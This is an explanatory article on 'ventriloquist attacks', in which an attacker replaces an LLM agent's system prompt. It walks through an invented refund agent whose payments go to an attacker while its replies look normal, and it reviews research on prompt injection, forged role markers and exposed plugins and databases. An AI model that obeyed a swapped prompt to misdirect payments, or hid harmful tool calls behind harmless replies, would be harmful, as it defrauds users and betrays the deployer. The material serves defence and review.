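# Ventriloquist attacks on LLM agents: replacement of the system prompt, and how to find, test and prevent it

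## What a ventriloquist attack is

In a ventriloquist attack, someone replaces an AI agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its deployer, and so makes the agent carry out operations that the deployer did not authorise. The agent keeps using its own tools and credentials, and the people who work with it see the same product as before. The name is not in common use, but researchers have studied a closely related attack called "system prompt poisoning".

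Nous Research, an AI developer, similarly compared AI-run social media accounts to a puppet show: as long as the strings exist, nobody in the audience can prove that the puppet moves on its own, and followers cannot tell when a developer changes the account's behaviour. The puppeteer in that comparison is the account's own developer, whereas in a ventriloquist attack it is an outsider, or an insider acting without permission, and the deployer cannot tell when the behaviour is changed either.

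### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools that act on other systems, such as a mailbox, a database or a command line. To send an email, for example, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its arguments (here, the message and the address). The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a final answer, which the harness passes to the user.

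The test suite *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) contains a simple example. The system prompt makes the agent a system administrator who maintains computers, allocates resources and manages user rights. The user message is a request to find and patch outdated software. The agent should first call a tool named System Monitor, read the result, and then call Update Manager. It also has a tool named Data Export, which it does not need for this task.

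Credentials are the keys, passwords and access tokens that make other systems accept the agent's calls. A mail server or database checks the credential and its permissions, but cannot check the instructions that led to the call. In Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us*, a firm that tests AI products by attacking them divides the risk into three parts: the model chooses the action, the tools make it possible, and the access determines the size of the damage.

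A model's output has a real effect only if other software acts on it, and that software can fail or reject the output. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a model, a parser that turns the model's text into actions, and an environment that those actions change. They attacked five agent set-ups with doctored images on web pages and measured success at each stage. The model produced the attacker's command text in 84.5% of trials, the parser recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the environment ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. An attacker who controls what a model writes therefore has less control over what the agent does, and how much less depends on the harness.

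### The instruction hierarchy

The system prompt, the user message, earlier turns and tool results all reach the model as one stream of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. To keep the sources apart, the software inserts special tokens that mark each stretch of text with a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) or tool. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these markers give the stream a logical structure but don't isolate instructions from data. The model still processes every token in the same way.

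Developers therefore train models to give the roles different weight. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces to Wallace and colleagues (2024). *ChatInject* (Chang, Lee and Jun) gives the order as system, user, assistant, tool output. The agent should treat tool results as information, never as commands. In an example from *PromptSleuth* (2025), the system prompt of an email assistant allows only spam detection. The assistant should then refuse a user's request for a poem, and it should treat an order inside an incoming email as text to classify.

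The hierarchy ranks text by the slot it arrives in. Ordinary text in the system slot carries no proof of who wrote it, so the model has no way to tell the deployer's instructions from someone else's, and an attacker who can write to that slot gets the deployer's rank. Training a model to follow the hierarchy better therefore helps against a hostile email but not against a replaced prompt, and a model that follows its system prompt more strictly may serve the attacker better. Replacing the prompt removes any rule that existed only there, but it doesn't remove the refusals that the model's maker trained into its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

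### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, what access the attacker starts with, and what lies out of reach.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacker wants the agent to make specific tool calls that serve the attacker's objective instead of the user's. A ventriloquist attacker has the same goal, but the attack also harms the deployer, because the agent acts with the deployer's authority.

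The attacker needs enough access to change the system prompt, either where it is stored or on its way to the model. An employee with editing rights already has this access. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2024 study, describes two other ways to get it. The study concerns attackers who want safety filters to reject legitimate requests, but they too must first alter a prompt template, the reusable text from which software builds a model's input. They can exploit a flaw in the software, such as one in the database tool Vanna that let outsiders run their own code. They can also pose as a helpful supplier of templates and let the victim install the altered text by hand, which is plausible because people copy recommended prompts from online articles.

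An attacker can also gain a foothold through the chat window, starting with prompt injection and ending with prompt replacement. The testers in the Mondaq account began with an ordinary user's access to a consumer assistant. They got the agent to compromise its own backend at the highest level of privilege, removed the guardrails from its prompt, and turned it into a tool for attacking other users. They say that many current products keep their safety rules as instructions in a configuration file, which the agent can sometimes edit. The firm sells such tests and describes the product only in general terms, so its account is evidence of one route in one product, not of how common the weakness is.

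With the foothold in place, the attacker can exchange the system prompt, whole or in part. Four other things stay as they were:

- **The model's weights.** The agent keeps its skills and its trained refusals.
- **The tools.** The attacker gets the functions that the deployer connected and no others. If none of an agent's tools can send or write anything, a new prompt does not add one that can.
- **The credentials.** The attacker need never see a password or key, because the agent uses them on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers know this pattern as the confused deputy problem.
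- **The visible interface.** The address, the login and the look of the product do not change. As *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* observes of agents in general, users tend to see only the final response, so harmful tool calls can go on out of their sight.

The threat model requires only that the attacker can edit the system prompt. Real intruders may have more access. Someone with full control of the server could also rewrite the tools, or copy the credentials and use them without the agent. The minimal case matters because organisations often guard text less closely than code or keys, even though the system prompt determines how an agent uses its keys.

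### How it differs from other attacks

A formula from Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, a defence against prompt injection, makes the differences exact. In slightly simplified notation, it gives the agent's next action as

T = A(S, U, H, C)

Here A is the agent, S the system prompt, U the user's message, H the history of earlier tool calls and their results, and C outside content the agent has retrieved, such as a web page or an email. T is a tool call (a function name and its arguments), or nothing if the agent calls no tool. Each attack alters one term on the right-hand side, and only prompt replacement alters S.

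| Attack | Term that changes | Access the attacker needs | Where the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt replacement | S | Write access to the system prompt or to its path to the model | Every session that loads the prompt |
| Direct prompt injection | U | The position of a user | The attacker's own session |
| Indirect prompt injection | C | Write access to something the agent reads | Tasks that retrieve that content |
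| Jailbreaking | Usually U | The position of a user | The attacker's own session |
| Memory poisoning | C, through notes saved earlier | An earlier session, or content the agent stored | Later sessions that recall the notes |
| Model substitution | A | Control over which model the harness calls | Every session that uses the new model |

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* illustrates direct and indirect prompt injection with a system administrator agent. In the direct case, the attacker adds a command to the user's request, and the agent exports the latest financial reports. In the indirect case, the agent correctly calls System Monitor, but the attacker has tampered with the result, and the agent then exports the same reports. Under prompt replacement, the request and the monitor's result could both be genuine, because the attacker would have changed the system prompt to make the export part of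 the agent's job.

Prompt injection and prompt replacement have different causes. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines prompt injection as an exploit of the model's inability to reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content. Prompt replacement doesn't depend on that inability, because the attacker's text is in the system prompt itself. Even a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would obey it, so progress against prompt injection does not carry over to prompt replacement.

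A jailbreak differs from a ventriloquist attack mainly in its aim, which is to make the model produce something its maker trained it to refuse. The user of a jailbreak knows what is happening, whereas the users of a ventriloquised agent are innocent. (Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a system prompt, so the categories overlap.) The operation that a ventriloquist attacker wants may also look harmless by itself. Forwarding a document or changing a supplier's bank details is routine office work, so a model's refusal training may not prevent it.

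Memory poisoning is closer to a ventriloquist attack because it also lasts. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the attacker plants a malicious rule, a forged authorisation or a false fact in one session, and the agent acts on it in a later one. Whether such an attack counts as a ventriloquist attack can depend on how the harness loads saved notes. The system prompt remains intact if the harness recalls them as data, but if it copies them into the system prompt at the start of each session, anyone who can write a note can write part of the prompt, and memory poisoning becomes prompt replacement. The same applies to skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that some agents load.

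Model substitution keeps an agent's instructions but changes the model that executes them. *Cut the Crap* (2024), a study of how groups of cooperating agents exchange messages, includes one experiment with a rewritten prompt and one with a substituted model. In the first, the experimenters rewrote an agent's role prompt so that it gave wrong answers and false analysis. In the second, they kept the role and replaced the capable model with a dummy that produced incoherent text. Incoherent text is easy to notice, whereas a rewritten prompt leaves a competent model working towards the wrong goal.

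Papers define these categories differently. *Takedown* (2025), on attacks against coding agents, counts instructions appended to either the system prompt or the user's input as direct prompt injection. Under the definition above, an unauthorised addition to the system prompt is prompt replacement, because the system prompt is no longer the text the deployer released. To interpret a product's claim that it resists "prompt injection", a reader needs to know which of the terms S, U, H and C its testers allowed the attacker to write to.

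### Why prompt-injection results do not cover it

Most researchers answer that question by ruling S out. Ying and colleagues assume an adversary who cannot modify the agent, the system prompt or the tools. They tested 4,900 cases of direct injection, and 629 of indirect injection from AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. Without a defence, direct injection succeeded in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the technique. Within those limits, AgentVisor, the defence they tested, reduced the overall attack success rate to 0.65%, while the agents' performance on their proper tasks fell by 1.45% on average.

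AgentVisor places a supervising component between the agent and its tools. The supervisor never sees the raw outside content, so orders hidden there cannot reach it directly. It puts each proposed tool call through three checks. The suitability check tests whether the system prompt permits this tool for this kind of assistant. The taint check tests whether the call serves the user's request or a legitimate step towards it. The integrity check compares the arguments, such as a recipient's address, with what the user specified. If a call fails, the supervisor sends the agent an explanation, the agent revises the call once, and the revised call runs.

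If an attacker replaces the system prompt S, the suitability check would measure the tool against the attacker's policy, unless the supervisor kept its own copy of the original prompt. The other two checks do not use the system prompt, so they might still flag an export that no user had requested. But the flagged call goes back to an agent that is following the attacker's instructions. The agent could propose the same export again, and AgentVisor runs the second attempt without another audit. These outcomes are inferred from the design. Ying and colleagues did not test this case because their assumptions exclude it, so the 0.65% result does not apply to it.

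Threat models that give the attacker extensive knowledge of the system also rule out editing the system prompt. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), the attacker knows the exact system prompt and all the model's parameters but cannot edit the prompt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also gives the attacker full knowledge but no control over the prompt. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A leaked system prompt may embarrass a deployer and help an attacker plan, but the agent still runs on the deployer's instructions.

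Other papers give the attacker less access. In *PromptSleuth*, the attacker is a malicious customer who can fill in any field open to users but has no access to the hidden system prompt, the stored memory or the server's code. Liu and colleagues bar their attacker from the system prompt, the weights and the parser. *IterInject* (2026) excludes infrastructure compromises, and *Beyond Handcrafted Security* assumes the harness is intact. These limits are reasonable for studying hostile content, which any stranger can send to an agent, but they mean a defence can score very well across this literature without anyone having tested it against a replaced system prompt.

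### The boundary case: forged role markers

One family of attacks gives text the authority of a system or user message without changing the real system prompt. The model uses markers in its input to tell roles apart, so an attacker can place imitation markers in a web page or document. When the agent retrieves that text as data, the model may treat part of it as a higher-priority message.

Deng and colleagues built Phantom, an automated search for effective forgeries that needs no access to a model's weights or system prompt. On AgentDojo, it succeeded in 79.76% of attempts on average across seven closed-source agents running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. In a survey of 942 commercial agents, they found more than 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. Chang and colleagues report that forged markers raised the average attack success rate from roughly 5–15% to 32–52%.

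Ye and colleagues give a reason to doubt that stripping markers out of retrieved text is a sufficient remedy. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which role the model assigns to each token. The training text was identical for every role, so only the markers differed. They then tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening and found that the way the text sounded outweighed its markers. The model's reasoning registered as its own reasoning at 85% with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as user text.

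That case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same pattern appeared in other models. The researchers also tested whether the pattern affects behaviour by asking agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. An ordinary injected command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

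Agent data injection is less similar to prompt replacement. *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how an attacker forges small facts that an agent relies on, such as the author of a comment or the identity of a button. The priority of instructions doesn't change, and the agent continues the user's task using false information.

A deployer can distinguish the two attacks by where the hostile text is. With forged markers, the text is in retrieved content and affects the tasks that read that content. Comparing the stored system prompt with the approved version would show no difference, and restoring the prompt would not help. If an attacker has replaced the system prompt, the same comparison can reveal the change, provided it covers the text that actually reaches the model. Every user's session runs on the attacker's instructions until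 someone restores the correct prompt.

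## How a replaced prompt redirects the agent while the interface stays the same

An invented online shop has a refund agent that answers 400 requests a day, and the average refund is $40. A customer logs in on the shop's website, opens the chat and explains what went wrong. The agent has three tools: one looks up an order, one pays a refund, and one passes a difficult case to staff. The refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a payee (the card or account that receives the money). It accepts any payee because the shop sometimes refunds a customer whose old card has expired.

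Under the approved prompt, the agent must check that the order falls within the return period, pay the refund to the card used for the purchase, and confirm the payment politely. No code in the harness, the refund tool or the payment service enforces the choice of card, so anyone who can edit the prompt can change where the money goes.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The harness first loads the system prompt from wherever the deployer keeps it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads its instructions from a file if the user's configuration names one and otherwise uses instructions that come with the software. Replacing the prompt changes the text the harness loads but not the code it runs.

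Codex also keeps its requests stateless. The harness resends the instructions and the whole conversation each time it queries the model, so the server doesn't have to store them. If an attacker has replaced the instructions, the model has no record of the earlier ones to compare them with. The change affects conversations already under way if the harness rereads the prompt for every request, but not if it keeps a copy from the start of the session.

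The harness then adds the tool descriptions and the customer's message. The system prompt the model receives can therefore be longer than the text the deployer wrote. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools*, the Claude API combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and the deployer's text into one system prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's server supplies its own system message, while the software on the user's machine supplies the tools and the instructions. An attacker who changes only the deployer's text leaves the other parts unchanged, including the customer's message.

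The tool definitions can preserve some of the shop's policy. Anthropic advises developers to state in each tool's description when the model should and shouldn't use it. If the refund tool's description limited refunds to the original card, the model would still receive that rule after the system prompt was replaced, along with an instruction that contradicts it. It is uncertain which of the two the model would follow.

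Next, the model chooses what to do, and prompt replacement redirects the agent at this step. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that, by default, Claude decides on each turn whether to call a tool or answer directly, and that developers can use the system prompt to make tool calls more or less likely. The model's weights and the customer's words stay the same, but different instructions can lead the model to call a different tool, or the same tool with different arguments. With the approved prompt, the model looks up the order for the broken kettle and then writes a call that refunds $40 to the customer's card. The attacker's prompt can change the payee to any account the attacker chooses.

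The harness then runs the refund call as it did before the replacement. It receives a valid tool name with arguments of the right type, attaches the shop's credentials and sends the call to the payment service, which accepts it. With Claude, a few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

After the payment goes through, the model writes a closing message to the customer. Bolin gives the example of a closing message reporting that the agent has added a file, and he notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine. The model writes the closing message separately from its actions, and the harness does not have to check it against the tool log. Developers can also use the system prompt to guide how the model describes its actions to users, so a replaced prompt can change both what the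 agent does and how it describes what it did.

### One refund before and after

The table summarises the customer's conversation and the agent's tool log under each prompt.

| | Approved prompt | Replaced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Reports a broken kettle and asks for a refund | The same |
| Order lookup | Finds a $40 order within the return period | The same |
| Refund call | $40 to the customer's card | $40 to an account the attacker controls |
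| Payment service's result | Success | Success |
| Visible reply | Apologises, confirms a $40 refund and mentions a wait of several days | The same |

Only the payee differs. The customer cannot see the tool log, and the reply is partly true, since the shop did pay out $40 for that order. The customer will probably discover the problem only when the money fails to arrive, and may suspect the bank first. A manager who watches the number and total value of refunds would notice nothing unusual. The log shows the change only if it records the full arguments of each call, not just the tool's name, the amount and the result.

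The attacker could instead have the agent pay the customer correctly and then issue another refund for the same order. Customers would have no reason to complain, but the log would contain two payments for one order and the shop's daily total would rise. If the attacker redirects the original payment, the totals stay normal but customers don't receive their money.

### Why the user notices nothing

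Replacing the system prompt leaves the website, the login and the displayed model name unchanged. The agent's tone may change, because it depends partly on the prompt, but an attacker who can edit the prompt can often read it too, and so can keep the passages that set the tone.

An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what it did, even when nobody has attacked the agent. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports cases in which a model issued the tool call for a request and then declined the request in its text. A user who read only the refusal would have assumed that the agent had done nothing.

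Two experiments with chatbots suggest that people notice little when hidden instructions work against them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, after randomly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five frontier models. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. When they also instructed it to conceal the promotion, 40.7% did, and only 14.6% of participants reported any bias.

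The researchers also measured what share of the books participants flagged as promoted were actually sponsored, and gave a score of zero to anyone who noticed no bias. The average in the concealed condition was 9.5%. Among people who noticed bias, accuracy was 68%, so the main difficulty was noticing it. Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence by about a third, because it had to promote the books less openly. A refund agent would not have this problem, because it can send money to the wrong account without persuading anyone.

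The randomised trial in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) resembles prompt replacement more closely. It used 12 chatbots, made by combining four system prompts with three open models, and each of 502 participants talked to one. For each model, the harmful and harmless versions differed only in the system prompt. The harmful versions obtained significantly more personal information. The subtlest prompt was among the most effective, yet in many respects participants viewed its privacy risk and trustworthiness much as they viewed the harmless chatbot's.

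Neither experiment tested harmful tool calls, and each participant saw only one version of the system. A regular user who knows how an agent normally behaves might notice more. The shop's customers have less chance to notice, because most people rarely ask the same shop for a refund.

### When data leaves behind a harmless reply

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between an agent's reply and its actions under a different attack, implicit prompt injection. This is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the hostile text enters through something the software does automatically. Many assistants fetch a preview of any web address that appears in a conversation, including the page's title and description. An instruction hidden there reaches the model without the user asking for it or seeing it.

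The researchers, who work at eBay, built a test agent on one small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and ran it on their own machines. The user's message was always a request to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send private data to an outside server, and the researchers recorded every request that reached that server. They varied three things:

- where the instruction appeared (the title, the description, the body or the text of a link)
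- whether the address led straight to the page or through redirects
- whether the agent had to send the data whole or in four fragments

This gave 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. With 30 runs of each, there were 480 runs in total.

The agent contacted the outside server in 423 of 480 attack runs (88.1%). It did so in 238 of the 240 runs where it had to send the data whole and 185 of the 240 where it had to split the data, so splitting made the attack less reliable. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer to the user remained harmless, so a safety check that read only that answer would have missed them. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

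In this study, the hostile text came from a web page and the system prompt stayed intact, so the 88.1% figure does not estimate how often a replaced prompt would succeed. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because the model could see the private data directly and its system prompt contained little more than the format for tool calls. The result is relevant to ventriloquist attacks only because it shows that an agent can complete the user's task, give a normal answer and still do harm through its tools. At the shop, a filter that scanned the refund agent's replies would likewise find nothing wrong.

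### Three forms of replacement

An attacker can replace the whole prompt, make a small edit to an otherwise genuine prompt, or add an instruction that applies only under a condition. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) distinguishes between inserting text into an existing prompt and writing a new one, but defines both by their effect. A prompt counts as poisoned if, for some set of user messages, the model's output differs from its output under the original prompt.

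The same idea can be applied to an agent's tool calls, using the earlier formula T = A(S, U, H, C). If S′ is the attacker's prompt, and the history H and outside content C are held fixed, the affected set X contains every user message U for which the two prompts lead to different calls:

X = { U : A(S′, U, H, C) ≠ A(S, U, H, C) }

This set alone is not enough to identify an attack, because a deployer who improves a prompt also changes the agent's calls. But its size helps explain how visible each form of replacement is in ordinary use.

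Replacing the whole prompt tends to affect the most messages, because the agent loses every instruction that the attacker's text leaves out. The refund agent might ignore the return period, answer questions it used to decline or stop passing difficult cases to staff. People who work with it could notice such changes quickly. An attacker can avoid this by copying most of the old prompt, so that the replacement behaves much like a small edit.

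A small edit to the payee rule would redirect every refund and change nothing else. The conversations would look normal, and someone skimming a long prompt could easily miss one altered sentence. But at 400 requests a day, many customers would soon be missing money, and complaints would build up once the usual refund wait had passed.

A conditional instruction affects few messages by design. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* includes a version for agents, in which the attacker hides an instruction in the system prompt that takes effect only in specific circumstances, and the agent is meant to act correctly otherwise. At the shop, the condition might be a particular type of product. If it applied to 1% of requests, it would affect about four of the 400 refunds each day. Someone who checked 20 of a day's refund records at random would miss all four about 81% of the time.

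*PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) tested system prompts designed to make chatbots answer targeted questions wrongly and other questions normally. It scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. With GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the score on targeted questions was 99 under an ordinary handwritten prompt and 52 under the poisoned one. On other questions, the scores were 68 and 71, so a routine quality check would have found no decline.

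The smaller models Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B lost about 20 points on ordinary questions, a drop that a deployer who tracked answer quality might notice. The experiments used single questions without tools, and the tests on OpenAI's models covered only ten targeted questions each. Pham and Le did not study whether people would detect the poisoned prompts in practice.

### What a replaced prompt cannot do

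Replacing the prompt does not give the agent new permissions. If the payment service rejected any refund larger than the original order, the attacker could not take more than the $40 paid for the kettle.

A limit that software enforces also holds when someone changes the text that describes it. Codex sends the model a message about its sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. If someone altered that message, the model would be misinformed about the sandbox, but the sandbox would still block the same commands. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

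Lan and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested defences against their web-page attack, with 30 runs for each defence. Without a defence, the agent contacted the outside server in every run. A warning in the system prompt not to follow instructions from web content reduced this to 66.7% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the software checked each use of the tool against a list of permitted web domains, though the attacker's address in this test was clearly outside the list. Someone who replaced the system prompt could delete the warning, but the software would still check the list.

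The model may also refuse the attacker's instructions. All the models that Zhan and colleagues used refused when plainly instructed to ask users for personal information, so the researchers had to rewrite the prompts. A refund agent has less reason to refuse, because paying $40 to a new account can be a legitimate request. A model that refuses a request in chat may also still make unsafe tool calls when given the same request. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models access to tools, and 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat led to unsafe calls. If the refund agent did refuse, customers might receive an odd reply or no refund, and their complaints could alert the shop to the changed prompt.

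## Finding where the prompt can be replaced: applications, databases and suppliers

The refund agent's exposure depends on who can change its system prompt, and many deployers would find that hard to say. Since the model may receive more than the shop's own instructions, a review should list every piece of text that reaches it in the system role and ask four questions about each:

1. Which system stores it?
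2. Who can write to it, counting software accounts as well as people?
3. What foothold would an outsider need to write to it?
4. Does a change leave a record that shows the old text, the new text and the account responsible?

Most of the public cases show only that someone could have written to a prompt. Confirmed harm is much rarer.

### Chat products that trust the browser

Many small businesses run their customer-service chatbot on a third-party plugin that connects their website to a commercial language model. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web*. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in a web crawl from August 2024 and on 17,474 in a crawl from April 2025.

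The main weakness is that some plugins store the conversation history in the visitor's browser rather than on a server. Eight of the 17 plugins, in use on about 8,000 websites, do this, and the browser sends the history back with each new message. Visitors can alter what their browsers send, and none of the eight plugins checked that the history was genuine. Seven accepted forged system and assistant messages, while the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages.

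An outsider therefore needs only to be able to open the chat. The site owner is also unlikely to notice, because none of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in its dashboard. With three of them, the owner could find the messages in the model provider's logs, but would have to know to look there.

The deployer's system prompt stayed in the model's input during these attacks, so the forged message added instructions without removing any. It affected only the conversation that contained it, so an attacker could not use this weakness to redirect refunds that other customers requested in their own conversations. But the forged conversation still runs with the shop's tools and credentials. A visitor to the invented shop might, for example, add an instruction that waives the return period and then claim a refund on an old purchase.

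One plugin, active on more than 130 websites, contacted the model provider directly from the visitor's browser and exposed the site owner's access key. If the browser assembles the whole request, a visitor could presumably leave out the site owner's prompt.

Kaya and colleagues also tested the weakness on live websites. They randomly chose 300 sites that used the most popular plugin and asked each site's chatbot for its system prompt. A plain request succeeded on 1% of the sites, compared with 56% with a forged system message and 55% with a forged assistant message. In total, the researchers extracted prompts from 219 chatbots. They stayed within their own temporary conversations and did not try to misuse any site's tools. The test shows that forged messages reached and influenced live chatbots, but not that anyone had used the weakness to cause damage.

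The researchers tested tool misuse on a simulated chatbot instead. The chatbot sold water bottles and could post a notice to one channel of the company's internal chat when a customer mentioned certain topics. In one test, the attacker tried to make it write code, which is outside a sales agent's job. In another, the attacker tried to make it post a suspicious link to a channel the whole company reads. The table gives the share of successful runs for five OpenAI models, with ten runs per model in each cell.

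| Attacker's goal and the deployer's prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code; lenient prompt | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Write code; prompt that forbids coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse the tool; lenient prompt | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Misuse the tool; prompt that forbids coding | 60% | 36% | 2% |

The stricter prompt greatly reduced unauthorised coding but did nothing to prevent misuse of the tool. Under the stricter prompt, a forged system message succeeded in every run on three of the models and in no run on the other two, so the rise from 30% to 60% does not show a general effect of strict prompts. On the three Gemini models in the study, an ordinary user message caused misuse of the tool every time, so forging a role gave the attacker no advantage. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

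Tools were uncommon in these products when the study ended. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 of its chatbots with tools switched on. In 42 of these, the site owners had defined their own tools, for jobs such as tracking orders. The researchers did not test these custom tools, which would include any refund tool, because doing so would have interfered with real businesses.

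Kaya and colleagues told the affected suppliers about the forged histories in October 2024. By December, the supplier of the most popular plugin had removed the weakness by moving message handling to its server. Another supplier replied that some of its customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. Its plugin remained vulnerable, though it now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other suppliers did not reply or had not fixed the problem when the study appeared. A deployer who uses such a plugin should ask the supplier where it stores the conversation and whether the server rejects any system message from a browser.

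### Customer reviews in the system prompt

Visitors may also be able to add text to the system prompt without modifying a request. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the deployer's website so that the chatbot can answer questions about products. The copying software generally takes all the visible text on a page, including reviews and comments from strangers. Seven plugins pass that text to the model in the system role, and at least three of those attach it to the end of the system prompt.

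With such a plugin, anyone who can post a review may be able to write part of the system prompt. The effect lasts because the plugin can retrieve the review whenever a customer asks about the product. This is closer to a ventriloquist attack than a forged history is, since innocent customers receive the altered answers.

Kaya and colleagues randomly sampled 100 online shops with working chatbots on the most popular plugin to find out how many were already exposed. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews on their product pages. When the researchers asked those shops' chatbots about particular reviews, 13 gave details that could only have come from the reviews. The researchers posted nothing and found no planted instructions, so the 13 shops were exposed but not necessarily attacked.

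In a simulation, researchers planted a review containing instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a competitor's products and show the results. Across 11 models with a lenient system prompt, the attack succeeded in about 40% of runs when the software attached the review to the system prompt, and in 13% when it labelled the review as a tool result. Attaching the review to the system prompt worked particularly well on several of the larger models, which the researchers attribute to these models' greater ability to follow instructions in a system prompt.

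Only two of the affected plugins show the site owner which text they retrieved. A deployer reviewing exposure should therefore ask the supplier which role the plugin gives the retrieved text. The prompt in the dashboard does not show this, because the plugin adds the retrieved text later.

### Prompts in databases and admin panels

A prompt kept on a server is only as secure as the server. Many web applications store their prompts in the same database as customer records and conversations, so that staff can edit the prompts in an admin panel without a programmer. Any flaw that lets an outsider write to the database may also let them change the prompt.

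The best-known flaw of this type is SQL injection, in which an application runs part of a visitor's input as a database command. Kaya and colleagues excluded such flaws from their study, but note that the two most popular WordPress plugins they examined each had more than ten entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, for problems that included SQL injection.

The most prominent case concerns Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. In March 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, reported that its software agent had gained read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent needed no account because one part of the application accepted requests without a login and was open to SQL injection.

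CodeWall says that the database also contained Lilli's system prompts, which set out how it answered questions, what it refused to do and how it cited sources. It counted 95 configurations across 12 types of model. According to CodeWall's post, write access would have let an attacker change the prompts with a single command and without releasing new code. The post does not report that the agent or anyone else did so.

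McKinsey has confirmed only part of this account. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) acknowledges a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It also says that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention the prompts or write access.

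CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the claim about the prompts, but that is weaker evidence than a public confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* attributes the claim of write access to CodeWall and lists separately what McKinsey confirmed. The case shows that Lilli had a serious vulnerability, but the claim that its prompts could be rewritten comes only from CodeWall. Neither company has reported any harm from a changed prompt.

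The logs many companies rely on, such as those for new software releases and altered files, would not show a prompt modified in a database. The database itself can record who changed a row and what it contained before, but someone has to switch that feature on and protect the record. CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is therefore too strong as a general statement. CodeWall doesn't say what Lilli's database recorded.

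Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, treats the Lilli case as an ordinary failure of web security. It advises companies to audit the controls that determine what an assistant can see, write and retrieve, as well as any routes into the application that bypass the normal login. For system prompts, the most useful check is which database account the public-facing part of the application uses. The chat only needs to read the prompt. If its account can also write to the table that holds the prompt, a flaw anywhere in the chat could let an attacker replace it. Limiting write access to a separate account for the admin panel would remove that route.

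An attacker needs only a stolen password to log in to the admin panel and edit the prompt in the ordinary form. The record, if there is one, will show a normal edit by an authorised person. With a commercial plugin, the panel often belongs to the supplier, so the supplier's staff and anyone who breaks into its systems can also access the prompt.

An agent's own tools can give attackers another route to stored prompts. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two authorised break-in tests that their team at IBM carried out on proprietary products in 2025. One product was an assistant that fixed bugs in software projects. The testers found that anyone who could file a bug report could get the assistant to run commands on its host computers. From there, the testers reached cloud storage that held copies of other projects.

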